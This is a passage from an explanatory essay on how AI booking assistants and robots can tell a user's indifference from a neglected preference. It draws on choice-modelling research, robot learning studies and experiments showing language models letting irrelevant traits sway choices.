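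Master lists and warnings may have a similar effect. A student who reads that most people forget half of their objectives is under some pressure to come up with more. Side-by-side comparison can also make small differences seem important. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues tested the argument that people compare options when they choose but then live with only one. The results were mixed. According to FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalog of replications, people who compared scenarios side by side overestimated how much happier they would be to sell 160 copies of a book than 80, but they didn't overestimate the effect of differences in kind. A guest who compares rooms at 32 and 36 decibels may pay for a difference they would never notice in bed.

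The usual reply is that analysts can check whether a preference is stable. If a question created the preference, the answer should change with the wording or fade after a few days. The work on omitted objectives offers some evidence that these preferences are stable. Students who had made their lists with examples, with categories or with no help later checked similar numbers of items on the master list. The internship students still rated their omitted objectives highly about five days after checking them. They gave only 2.9 out of 9 to mentoring other employees, an objective the researchers had invented, so they weren't rating everything as important.

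These checks are not conclusive. All the students saw the same master list, so it could have influenced every group equally. The internship students had already checked the omitted objectives as relevant, but not the invented one, and may have wanted to be consistent with those answers.

A stronger test would look at people who were never asked. If guests complain about noise after booking without being asked about it, a question can't have created their preference. A booking company could ask a random half of its guests about noise, then compare the other half's complaints with the noise levels in their rooms.

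For a single booking, the assistant can ask about the same attribute in two ways, such as how much the guest would pay for a quieter room and what discount would make up for a noisier one. The two amounts needn't match exactly, but they should indicate the same preference. If the preference reverses with the wording, the assistant should treat the attribute as unsettled. The question itself may have prompted a consistent preference, but the preference is still worth respecting if it lasts, as when a guest who learned about refundable rates yesterday would still pay $20 for one next week.

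### When silence is good evidence

Silence is evidence of indifference when a guest who cared would almost certainly have spoken. Suppose a regular visitor to Vienna sees three rooms side by side, at 32, 48 and 65 decibels, with a note on the usual range and a button labeled "quieter". The visitor comments on the price and the beds but not on the noise. If m is now 0.9 and q is still 0.5, the probability of indifference is 0.91. It would be higher if the assistant were sure the visitor had looked at the noise figures. Like a swing weight, the conclusion holds only for the range of levels on the screen.

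A long and detailed request can still omit important preferences. An assistant can't safely assume that a guest who specifies the pillows would also have mentioned noise if it mattered. In the first study of omitted objectives, almost all the students listed some objectives that they didn't rank in their top ten, and most left out at least one of their top five.

The starting probability that a guest cares about something matters as much as their silence about it. Hardly anyone cares who made the hotel's lift, so an assistant can safely ignore it whether or not the guest would mention such a preference. But if 98% of guests want a lock on the door and only 1% of those would think to say so, silence leaves the probability that a guest is indifferent at about 2%, where it started.

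## Inferring indifference from choices and demonstrations

A guest who has never mentioned noise, and whose last six rooms measured anywhere from 34 to 68 decibels, may not care about noise. They may also never have looked at the noise figures, so an assistant could be wrong to infer indifference from their bookings. Robots that learn tasks by watching people face the same problem. Someone who carries a cup of coffee across a table, sometimes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it, may not mind how close the cup gets, or may be concentrating on not spilling.

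### Attention times weight

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, put this ambiguity into a formula. They use the roboticists' word "feature" for an attribute, such as the cup's distance from the laptop. In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates a path τ is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

Here φ₁(τ) is the level of the first feature, summed along the path, and θ₁ is its weight. The new term β₁, which is zero or more, is the attention the person pays to that feature. People in this model tend to choose better paths, but less reliably for features they attend to less.

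Attention and weight appear only as a product. Suppose two paths differ only in that one scores a unit higher on distance from the laptop:

| Attention β | Weight θ | How likely the farther path is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 times as likely as the nearer one |
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times as likely |
| 0 | 2 | Equally likely |
| 2 | 0 | Equally likely |

Someone who cares about the laptop but doesn't attend to it behaves exactly like someone who watches it closely and doesn't care about it. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help tell them apart, because when attention is zero, every value of the person's weight on the laptop fits the demonstrations equally well. To distinguish them, the robot has to change the person's attention to the laptop while their weight on it stays the same.

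A low target is easier to recognize, because it leaves low values with little spread. Suppose an assistant looks at the noise levels of the rooms that five guests have booked:

| Guest | Average noise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care about noise | 50 dB | 13 dB |
| Wants quiet, but never looked at the figures | 50 dB | 13 dB |
| Wants quiet, and checked the figures | 32 dB | 2 dB |
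| Likes a moderately lively street, and checked | 50 dB | 2 dB |
| Doesn't care, but only visits a village where every hotel is quiet | 32 dB | 2 dB |

The village visitor looks like a light sleeper because the rooms in the village were all about equally quiet. To tell the two apart, the assistant has to look at the rooms they turned down. The light sleeper turned down louder rooms, but the village visitor was never offered any.

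### Weak preferences that look like none

Economists have studied a related problem in surveys that ask people to choose between invented options, such as train journeys with different fares and travel times. They use the choices to estimate how much weight people give each attribute. They call it attribute non-attendance when an attribute has no influence on someone's choices.

A common way to measure non-attendance is to assume that each attribute's weight is either zero or a single value estimated from the data. With six attributes, this gives 2⁶ = 64 classes of respondents, one for each combination of zero and non-zero weights. The researcher estimates the share of respondents in each class and treats the total share with a zero weight on fare as the share who ignored fare.

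Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argued that this method confuses ignoring an attribute with caring about it a little. If some people respond strongly to fare and others weakly, the single non-zero weight has to fit the strong responders, and zero may be the closest available weight for everyone else.

They first checked this by letting the data determine both weights. In a survey of 368 UK rail and bus commuters, the two weights for fare were about −11.7 and −0.85 per pound, and 52% of people were in the group with the weaker weight. Even that weight is a real preference, since making a trip £1 cheaper multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 2.3. The new model also fitted the choices much better than the one with a weight fixed at zero.

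But a model without a fixed zero can miss a small group who do ignore an attribute. Hess and colleagues therefore built a model that keeps the zero class and lets the other weights vary continuously from person to person. Those weights follow a lognormal distribution, which allows many values close to zero and a few very large ones. The table gives the estimated share of people with zero weight under each model, for some attributes in their three surveys.

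| Survey | Attribute | Zero or one fixed weight | Zero or a range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 368 UK commuters | Fare | 44% | 0% |
| | Crowding | 79% | 0% |
| | Average delay | 81% | 48% |
| 996 UK rail commuters | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| | Travel time | 42% | 11% |
| | Free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| 915 airline customers | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| | Refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

The wifi result is the most convincing case of people giving an attribute no weight. When both weights were estimated from the data, the smaller weight for wifi could not be distinguished from zero, and 92% of people were in the group with that weight. It is also plausible that many commuters have no use for wifi on a train, whereas few can be indifferent to the fare.

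The richer model reduces the confusion but doesn't remove it, and its results depend on the distribution chosen for the non-zero weights. Hess and colleagues still found it troubling that 16% of rail commuters appeared to ignore fare, and suggested that ignoring cost may be an artifact of surveys in which nobody spends real money. They also note that an estimated weight of zero applies only to the range of levels in the survey, and that a survey may contain too few choices in which a minor attribute could have changed the decision.

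Other researchers have found the same confusion. In *The confounding effects of consumer heterogeneity on model-based inference of attribute non-attendance*, Yoo (2012) used simulated examples to show how ordinary differences in taste can be mistaken for non-attendance, and called the estimated shares "necessarily ambiguous". In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (2022), Arora, Quaife and colleagues compared similar models on the job choices of 404 people. In the simple model, 100% of the 202 community health workers appeared to ignore salary and 70% appeared to ignore the quality of the facility. Both figures fell to zero in the richer model, although 68% still appeared to ignore workload.

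The salary result is less reassuring than it looks, because salary may have influenced some workers' choices without their understanding it. The workers seemed to prefer a salary 20% below average to an average one, and the researchers suspect that some read "20%" as a raise. Allowing for weak preferences can also raise the estimates. Among the 40 staff who didn't see patients, the share who appeared to ignore a job's effect on local health rose from less than half to 100%.

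Non-attendance doesn't disappear when researchers allow for differences in taste. In *When Zeros Count*, Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz (2023) found it in all ten applications they examined, including simple and high-stakes choices. Treating people who ignored an attribute as if they had considered it can distort how varied preferences appear. It may exaggerate the differences when people mostly agree on the direction, as with price, and understate them when some want more and others want less, as with nightlife.

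Many studies don't consider the possibility that people ignored some attributes. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, found that 48 of 70 choice experiments published in six environmental economics journals from 2021 to 2025 didn't mention it. Their own examples use an even simpler model, in which people either consider every attribute or ignore them all. It put about a quarter of 906 Florida residents in the group that ignored everything. The three researchers acknowledge that such a group may partly reflect differences in taste, and recommend the richer kind of model when this is a concern.

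### Why the weight was zero

Even a correct estimate of zero doesn't show whether a person was indifferent or inattentive. Heidenreich, Watson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decision heuristic or preference?* that most studies assume inattention, which can give misleading values if people were indifferent.

The difference can be large. Suppose 60% of guests would pay €40 for a quieter room, and noise has no effect on the choices of the other 40%. Quiet is worth €24 to the average guest if the 40% don't care about noise, but €40 if they didn't look at the noise figures and are otherwise like the 60%.

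One way to find out whether people who ignore an attribute are indifferent to it is to ask them. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) did this in *Attending to the Reasons for Attribute Non-attendance in Choice Experiments*. Some people said the attribute made no difference to them. Others said they wanted to simplify the choice, but their answers showed that they hadn't ignored the attribute completely. A third group ignored it as a kind of protest, so their choices revealed almost nothing about their preferences. An assistant that gave the attribute zero weight for all of these people would be right only about the first group.

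Eye tracking can help identify indifference, but where people look doesn't always show what they care about. Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues (2017), in *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments*, tracked people's gaze as they chose between coffees with sustainability labels. Some labels that people visually ignored had no effect on their choices. But price had an effect under every method the researchers tried, even when the eye tracker suggested that people had ignored it.

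### Finding neglected features by their spread

Merker and colleagues designed a robot that looks for features the user may have neglected and then asks about them. Users can neglect a feature for some of the same reasons that people leave objectives off their lists, and also because it is hard to guide a robot arm while watching several things at once. The method has six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.2, reads a description of the task and labels each feature relevant or irrelevant. The robot drops the irrelevant ones.
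2. The robot calculates how much each remaining feature varies across the user's demonstrations.
3. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, one for users who attend to the feature and one for users who don't. The researchers build these in advance from simulated demonstrations.
4. It picks the set of neglected features that best explains the variances.
5. It tells the user, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take this into account.
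6. It estimates the weights from all the demonstrations together. It assumes that the user paid little attention to the named features at first and a lot of attention to them afterwards.

The robot needs the reference distributions because a variance means little by itself. A spread of ten centimetres might be careless for the cup's height but careful for its distance from a person. The last two steps separate attention from weight. If the user now keeps well away from the laptop every time, its weight must be high. If the paths still vary as much as before, the robot can conclude that the user doesn't care.

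The third step can go wrong when the setting holds a feature constant. Merker and colleagues list this as one reason why demonstrations teach a feature badly, but their method treats low variance as a sign that the user taught it well. Suppose the laptop stays in a far corner and every path passes it at about the same distance. The robot may then treat the laptop feature as already learned. If the researchers simulate the reference demonstrations with the laptop in that same corner, both distributions will be narrow, and comparing them won't show whether the low variance comes from the user or the setting.

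In simulation, a robot arm had to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table, keeping the cup upright and close to the table while avoiding a laptop and a person. Simulated users gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these four features, then up to five more on the features the robot named. The robot generally learned the right behavior with fewer extra demonstrations than when it asked about features at random. Height above the table was a partial exception, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too. The test favored the robot's method because the simulated users followed the same attention formula that the robot used to interpret them.

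Twelve people then taught a real robot arm the same task. Before each demonstration, the robot gave no guidance, showed the path it would take, or named the neglected feature. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned behavior, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the robot did first | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 |
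| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Only naming the feature helped, but the gain was small and depended on the last step of the method. When the researchers treated all the demonstrations as equally informative about every feature, naming the feature also made the result worse, by 0.017. When they instead assumed that users in all three groups had focused on the neglected feature, the groups no longer differed significantly. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by showing the robot what the user was paying attention to.

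Naming a feature also doesn't tell the user what to demonstrate. When told the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people moved the cup as far away as they could. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than before. If the robot had first asked whether they wanted more or less distance, and whether they had a target distance in mind, it could have interpreted both kinds of demonstration.

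The study doesn't show that the method can recognize indifference. The researchers told all the participants that all four features mattered, and reminded them before each part. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could find neglected features in real people's demonstrations. In the simulations, the only features with zero weight were irrelevant objects that the language model was supposed to remove beforehand. The experiments are evidence that a robot can recover a preference someone failed to demonstrate. They didn't test whether a user who doesn't care about the laptop would show that in new demonstrations, or would start avoiding it out of politeness because the robot had mentioned it.

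### Three kinds of features and three priors

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for someone who already found the task difficult. In a sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu had the robot show two paths and ask which one the user prefers. The robot still uses the variances and the language model, but it now sorts the features into three groups and starts with a different belief about the weights in each group.

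| Group | Best guess for the weight | Confidence in that guess |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The estimate from the demonstrations | As strong as the demonstrations support |
| Underspecified | 0 | None |
| Irrelevant | 0 | High |

For a single feature, the belief has the form exp(−½λ(w − m)²), where w is the weight, m is the best guess and λ is the robot's confidence. When λ is 0, every weight is equally plausible, so the robot doesn't know whether the user cares about the feature. When λ is large and m is 0, the weight is almost certainly close to zero, so the robot believes the user doesn't care. A wide distribution over goal states could not distinguish these two cases. A hotel assistant could use the same form to record what it knows about a guest's view of cancellation terms.

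The robot then picks the two paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most. Since it is most uncertain about the underspecified features, it tends to show paths that differ in those features. It can also tell the user which features to focus on when answering.

Merker and colleagues tested this in 20 simulated configurations, using the coffee task and a second task in which the arm carried a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. They compared it with a standard method that starts from what the demonstrations suggest about every feature. The new method scored 13.0% higher on average after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration of the stove task. Telling the robot only which features were irrelevant helped less. Much of the gain seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly suggested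 about features the user had neglected.

Asking users to focus on the neglected features worked well at first, but when only one feature was underspecified, performance peaked early and then declined with more questions. The robot kept learning about that feature but learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. One participant in the user study was similarly unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest.

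In that study, twelve people each answered ten questions per task under four conditions, with and without the new starting beliefs and with and without the explanation. Both changes improved what the robot learned, and the combination worked best. People also found the questions easier with an explanation. But the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features, used a simulated user for the flawed demonstrations, and again told participants what mattered. The results show how useful a correct grouping can be, but not how often the robot would group the features correctly itself.

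In the simulations, when the robot wrongly classified a well-taught feature as underspecified, it threw away a good estimate and did worse until the user's answers replaced it. This mistake is fairly harmless because the robot then asks about the feature, but if it wrongly classifies a feature as irrelevant, it may never ask.

### Features the robot never asks about

A language model decides whether a feature is relevant by guessing what people in general would expect. In both studies, GPT-5.2 was prompted to label a feature relevant only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to "a clearly undesirable outcome". If this was unclear, the model had to label the feature irrelevant, so unclear cases were treated as indifference.

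On the coffee task, this rule is meant to remove the cup's distance from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. That is a sensible guess for most people, but if the bowl is a fragile heirloom, its owner may care about it more than about the laptop, and the robot won't ask. A hotel assistant with the same instructions might well drop the number of nearby bars because they don't keep most guests awake, which would fail the light sleeper.

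The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated users gave zero weight to every object that the researchers had added as a distraction, including the bowl. The tests show that filtering helps when the user's preferences are typical. To measure the risk, the researchers would need to include users who care about something unusual and count how often the robot asks them about it.

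One good reason to have a filter is that people would tire of a robot that asked about every object on the table. Merker and colleagues also want to limit computation, since eight features have 256 possible subsets and twenty have more than a million. This second reason is weaker. Their method already treats the variances as independent, given which features the user attended to. If it also assessed the relevance of each feature separately, twenty features would need only twenty comparisons.

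In the first method, the language model removes features before the robot looks at their variance, so the filter also discards evidence that could correct it. Suppose the model removes the bowl, but every path the user demonstrates stays the same distance from it, even though the bowl moves between demonstrations. Those paths are good evidence that the user cares about the bowl, but the robot no longer considers it. It would be safer to calculate the variances first and keep any feature that varies much less than it would if the user were ignoring it. How people arranged a room before the robot arrived can also be evidence of what they care about.

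The sequel allows for some doubt by asking the language model ten times about each feature. A feature counts as irrelevant if the model gives that answer most of the time, and the robot's confidence that the weight is near zero is proportional to the share of those answers. But a split vote lowers that confidence only a little. If a unanimous vote gives the weight a standard deviation of about 0.20 around zero, a vote of six to four widens it only to 0.26. If two more votes change sides, the feature counts as relevant, and the robot may start with no assumption about its weight.

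When the robot also tells the user what to focus on, it can't correct its mistakes about which features are relevant, because it assumes that the user's answers depend only on the underspecified features. No answer can then raise its estimate of how much the bowl matters. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the grouping carry over into the robot's beliefs, and leave updating the grouping as answers come in to future work.

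They also suggest that, before requesting any demonstrations, the robot could name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether those features matter. An indifferent user could then easily say so. This would protect the bowl only if the robot's list also included features that the language model had rejected, starting with those on which the model's ten answers disagreed.

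## Declared indifference and whether systems act on it

If a robot asks whether the bowl matters and the user says no, it has to record that answer differently from never having asked. Developers of dialogue systems that book restaurants and hotels have made this distinction for more than a decade. But the system also has to act on the answer. Recent experiments show that a language model can correctly report that a user doesn't care about something and still let it influence a choice.

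### A record with three kinds of entry

A booking system of this type keeps a record of what the user wants and updates it after each turn of the conversation. Researchers call this dialogue state tracking, and the entry for each attribute a "slot". According to the survey *Do you follow me?* (Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre, 2022), a slot can hold a specific value, such as Friday, or one of two special values. "Don't care" means that the user has no preference, and "none" means that the user hasn't specified anything. "Not mentioned" is a clearer name for "none", which doesn't mean that the user wants none of the attribute.

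Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *From Machine Reading Comprehension to Dialogue State Tracking*, give an example from MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations between people playing tourists and travel clerks. A guest asks for a cheap hotel. The clerk asks whether they have a specific area in mind, and the guest says no, it just has to be cheap, and then adds that they need parking. Suppose the guest later remembers a meeting and asks for somewhere in the centre. The record changes as follows:

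| After the guest has | Price | Area | Parking | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a cheap hotel | Cheap | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Answered the question about area and asked for parking | Cheap | Don't care | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Remembered the meeting | Cheap | Centre | Yes | Not mentioned |

Specific values work as filters, so after the second turn the system drops expensive hotels and those without parking. "Don't care" lets it offer hotels in any part of town without needing to ask about the area again. Mahdipour Aghabagher and Momtazi (2025), in *Hybrid Dialogue State Tracking for Persian Chatbots*, apply the same rule to a user who answers "whatever" when asked which film they want to see. Their system sets a flag and picks a film. If the answer is vague or off-topic, it asks again.

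When a preference is "not mentioned", a system may ask about it but doesn't always need to. If a guest wants a cheap hotel in the centre with parking and only one exists, their preference about internet can't change which hotel fits. Language models often fail to recognize this. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,320 tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group when one preference was unknown. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors came on tasks where it already had enough information to act. Part of this is due to how the tasks were worded. In a separate comparison, each pair of tasks contained one that required a question or a change to the request and one that didn't. Astra got both right in 76.7% of pairs, and in 98.3% when the prompt specified what an answer had to contain.

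The three kinds of entry can't express everything a guest might mean. Gao and colleagues' options for parking are "yes", "no", "don't care" and "not mentioned". "I don't need parking" could easily be recorded as "no", and a system that filtered on it would reject every hotel with a car park. The format also can't record a mild preference. A light sleeper who would like a street without bars has to either filter out every hotel near a bar or leave the preference out.

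### How well systems learned the distinction

"I don't care" doesn't name an attribute, so a system has to work out from the preceding question what it refers to. This was hard for early neural networks. Zilka and Jurcicek (2015), in *Incremental LSTM-Based Dialog State Tracker*, tested their tracker on conversations with telephone systems that recommended restaurants. Users could name any of about 90 kinds of food, but the most frequent entry was "don't care", which made up 25% of the correct food labels in the test data and 15% in the development data. The tracker got 81% of these entries right, while a competing tracker got 91%. When Zilka and Jurcicek used the competing tracker's predictions of which entries were "don't care" or empty, their accuracy on users' overall goals rose from 72% to 75%, compared with the other tracker's 77%.

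General-purpose language models introduced the opposite mistake. *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking* (Heck, Lubis and colleagues, 2023) found that an early version of ChatGPT caught more of the true "don't care" cases than a tracker trained for the task, but also used the label where it didn't belong. One user asked only for a taxi from a Pizza Hut after 4:30, and ChatGPT recorded that they didn't care which hotel they stayed in or what kind of attraction they visited. When ChatGPT wrongly filled in an attribute that the user hadn't specified, the entry was "don't care" about 35% of the time, compared with 5% for the trained tracker. Heck and colleagues think their prompt probably caused this. Still, the error is serious for a booking system, because it won't ask about an attribute marked "don't care".

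Later models made related mistakes. In *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025), a model correctly recorded that a user wanted Mediterranean food. When a second person said they would enjoy a Mediterranean meal in the centre of town, the model added that the first user didn't care about the area. Pyun, Park and Jo (2025), in *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples*, found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 sometimes made the opposite error, leaving entries out because they had misread a user's flexibility. These omissions carried over into later turns.

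The labels that researchers use to score these systems can be uncertain too. *A Two-dimensional Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking Evaluation Method using GPT-4* (2024) includes a request for an expensive Indian restaurant that MultiWOZ labels "don't care" for area. GPT-4, as the judge, accepted a record with no entry for area, on the grounds that the user hadn't mentioned a specific one. Either the user never mentioned area and MultiWOZ labeled that as indifference, or the user said any area would do and GPT-4 treated that as no mention.

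A model can also keep track of what a user wants and fail to use it. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight open models that search a database directly from the conversation, without writing out a record first. The researchers could usually read from a model's internal activity, just before it wrote its query, which attributes the user had constrained. But only 31.8% of the queries across five of the models were exactly right. A program that used those signals to correct the queries raised the figure to 62.1%.

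Dokme and Heck also found that when a user changes a value, the old one stays in the model's internal activity and still affects its behaviour. If "don't care" behaves like other values, a guest who remembers a meeting and changes the area from "don't care" to "centre" may still get some hotels outside the centre.

### Stated indifference and unrelated choices

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models act on stated indifference. It studies simulated users, which researchers create by describing a person to a language model and asking what that person would choose. If a researcher changes only the person's attitude to risk, choices unrelated to risk should stay the same.

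In one of their questions, the user picks between two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip. One is vivid tangerine and the other is muted pewter. The model answers once for a user who likes risk and once for a user who avoids it, under three conditions:

- **Unspecified:** the description doesn't mention color.
- **Directional:** it states a preference, such as "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes."
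- **Neutral:** it states that the user has no consistent leaning in color saturation.

The researchers measured how far the choice shifted with the total variation distance between the two sets of answers. With two options, this is simply the difference in how likely the model is to pick one of them:

S = |P(tangerine, risk-seeking user) − P(tangerine, cautious user)|

If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, S is 0.3. Ren and colleagues counted a case as shifted when S was above 0.15. A model that picks pewter every time for both users has an S of 0, as does one that picks it with probability 0.5 for both, so indifference doesn't require an even split.

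The main test used 477 artificial cases that paired risk with color, or patience with a preference for audible feedback from devices. The rules that generated the cases gave the first trait no influence on the second choice. The table shows how many cases shifted for each of five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. The middle column counts a case if it shifted under either of two opposite strong preferences.

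| Model | Shifted with a stated direction | Shifted with stated indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 6 (1.3%) | 180 (37.7%) |
| Qwen3 | 17 (3.6%) | 248 (52.0%) |
| Mistral | 0 (0%) | 285 (59.7%) |
| OLMo-2 | 8 (1.7%) | 288 (60.4%) |
| Gemma-2 | 8 (1.7%) | 364 (76.3%) |

Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. Shifts almost always went in the same direction whether the user stated indifference to color or sound or said nothing about them. Where both shifts were above the threshold, their directions matched in 1,237 of 1,240 comparisons. The models apparently associated a taste for risk with bright colors, even when the user had said they didn't care about color.

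The 477 cases use only 40 question texts, which limits their variety. The researchers therefore added 160 new questions written by a language model, including some about page layouts and some about red versus blue. With stated indifference, between 51% and 81% of these shifted, depending on the model. However, Qwen3 and OLMo-2 hardly shifted at all on red versus blue.

The models had often noticed the statement. Ren and colleagues asked them what the description stated, with "indifferent" and "not stated" as separate answer options. In 515 of 800 evaluations on the new questions, a model reported the indifference correctly at least 90% of the time and still shifted its choice by more than the threshold.

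### When the shift matters

An indifferent user has no reason to complain about either phone case, so an assistant may pick either for any reason. The shift is a problem for a researcher, who would mistake it for an effect of risk on taste. It becomes a problem for an assistant when the irrelevant attribute affects a choice between options that differ in something the user cares about.

The investment experiment tested whether a model acts on a user's declared indifference. In each of 60 questions, the model chose between two funds, one with more volatile returns. The description stated that the user was indifferent to color, and the prompt explained that the brochure colors were random. The experiment measured how much more often the model picked the volatile fund for a risk-seeking user than for a cautious one. When that fund had the vivid brochure, the difference was 0.950 on average.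 With the colors swapped and the funds unchanged, it fell by 25.5 percentage points to 0.695.

The color thus affected how the models ranked the funds, even though they identified the more volatile fund correctly 99% of the time. Complete indifference rules out such an effect. Telling the models to ignore the color didn't close the gap. The average combines three models with large gaps and two with almost none, so a developer would need to test the particular model that an assistant uses.

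The result may not carry over to assistants. The prompts told the models to answer on behalf of a described user, which is close to what a booking assistant does, but the users were invented and the choices affected no one. All the materials were in English. The researchers also tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, through their providers' online services and found unrelated shifts in all of them when the description left out the second attribute. But the detailed comparison of stated directions with stated indifference comes from open models that are smaller and older than the best current ones.

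### Why a stated direction works better

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of a text as they process later ones. A trait such as risk-taking could therefore influence the color choice by two routes. The model might add information about the trait to its representation of the statement of indifference while reading the description, or it might draw on the trait directly when it compares the options. Ren and colleagues blocked each route in turn on 80 questions. They also replaced parts of the model's internal processing of the neutral statement with the matching parts from a directional one.

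| Change to the model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| No change, with stated indifference | 0.328 |
| Block the route from the trait to the statement of indifference | 0.404 |
| Block the route from the trait to the comparison of options | 0.065 |
| Use the directional statement's attention pattern | 0.271 |
| Use the directional statement's content | 0.018 |

Most of the unwanted influence thus enters when the model compares the options. The model still considers the trait when the user states a direction, but the stated direction outweighs it. A statement of indifference favours neither option, so it can't outweigh the trait. The results for milder preferences fit this explanation. When the description stated that the user "somewhat" preferred the vivid or audible option, 13 to 64 of the 477 cases shifted, depending on the model, which is more than with most strong preferences but far fewer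 than with indifference.

Blocking the second route is impractical because the model also needs it for choices that should depend on the trait. Fully blocking it cut the model's response to risk or patience on relevant questions to 3% of normal. Blocking a fifth of the attention units involved cut the response to 52% of normal and still didn't remove the shift.

Changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Rewording the neutral statement, limiting the trait's scope and adding a longer life story all left many choices shifting. Adding "indifferent" to the list of answers left the shifts in place or, in OLMo-2, weakened the model's response to the trait itself. Instructing the model to assume ordinary tastes worked on most tasks, but only by assuming the user preferred the plainer option. A hotel assistant with that instruction might book a more expensive hotel on a quiet street for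 someone who doesn't care.

### What a specification format needs

A slider stores one number, and a dialogue record stores one entry per attribute. The earlier loss formula needs two numbers, a weight and a target, but it has no place for an attribute that nobody has discussed. A specification therefore needs at least three fields for each attribute: the target, the weight, and whether the user has been asked. For nightlife near a hotel, they could look like this:

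| What the assistant knows | Asked? | Weight | Target | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | No | Blank | Blank | Ask, or use a default |
| The guest doesn't care | Answered | 0 | Blank | Ignore nightlife |
| The guest would pay €2 a night for each bar fewer | Answered | €2 per bar | As few as possible | Trade bars against price |
| The guest wants quiet, but hasn't said how much it is worth | Answered | Blank | As few as possible | Ask about a trade-off |
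| The guest cares, but hasn't said in which direction | Answered | Above 0 | Blank | Ask whether they want more or less |
| The guest couldn't answer | Asked, no clear answer | Blank | Blank | Show examples instead of repeating the question |

An assistant without a record of what it asked can't tell a guest who couldn't answer from one who was never asked. If the software also fills blank weights with 0, as many forms do, both guests look indifferent.

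A blank must therefore stay blank until there is evidence to fill it. The hotel preferences ChatGPT made up suggest that an assistant should also accept a weight of 0 only when it is accompanied by the user's own words expressing indifference. If a guest volunteers "I don't mind about bars", that counts as an answer even if the assistant never asked. The assistant should also record the range of levels each answer covered and any condition attached to it, such as traveling by train.

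The neutrality gap is a reason not to rely on a language model to give zero weight to an attribute the guest doesn't care about. Ordinary software can remove the attribute from the hotel descriptions before the model compares them, and keep it in the record in case the guest's plans change. The investment experiment offers some support for removing the attribute. Averaging over both arrangements of the brochure colors canceled much of the bias, but on four of the five models the measured effect of risk was still less than 90% of its size without colors.

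Removing a field won't hide everything, since a model could infer the nightlife from a hotel's name or address. A developer can check for this by swapping those details between two hotels and running the request again. A different recommendation is harmless if the hotels are otherwise equally good, but if one is clearly better on price or comfort, the change means nightlife is still influencing the choice.

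## Choosing a default or asking a question

An assistant with nothing recorded about cancellation terms can ask the guest or use a default. Suppose the guest in Vienna has chosen a room with two rates, and the flexible rate costs €12 more than the non-refundable one. Of the guests who say nothing about cancellation, 70% have no use for flexibility. The other 30% would be €60 worse off without it, after counting the €12 they saved.

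### What each mistake costs

The assistant can measure a booking's loss as how much worse off the guest is than they would be with the rate that suits them best. The expected loss is the average over all the guests the assistant might be dealing with.

| The assistant books | Loss if the guest has no use for flexibility (70%) | Loss if the guest needs it (30%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flexible rate | €12 | €0 | €8.40 |
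| The non-refundable rate | €0 | €60 | €18.00 |

The flexible rate is the better default, even though seven in ten guests would choose the other rate. If p is the probability that a guest needs flexibility, the flexible rate has the lower expected loss when 60p > 12(1 − p), that is, when p is above one sixth.

If the assistant asks and the answer settles the matter, every guest gets the right rate and the loss falls to zero. The answer is therefore worth €8.40. The assistant should ask when the time, annoyance and delay to the guest amount to less than that.

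The 30% has to be the share among guests who say nothing. Suppose instead that 30% of all guests need flexibility, and two thirds of them mention it unprompted. Of every 100 guests, 80 then say nothing, and only 10 of those need flexibility. At one in eight, the non-refundable rate becomes the better default. The better default changes once more than about 53% of the guests who need flexibility would say so. The business students who listed their objectives left out more than half of the ones that mattered to them, so an assistant shouldn't assume without evidence that so many guests would mention their need.

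Guests can also answer a question wrongly, like the one who had only ever booked refundable rooms and said "not really." If a third of the guests who need flexibility answer this way, an assistant that follows the answers has an expected loss of €6, and the question is worth only €2.40. If half of them do, the expected loss is €9, which is worse than booking the flexible rate for everyone, so there is no point in asking. A question that gives both prices and mentions a meeting that might move could be worth several euros more than a vague one.

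### Five ways to choose a default

Each way of choosing a default depends on a particular reading of the guest's silence.

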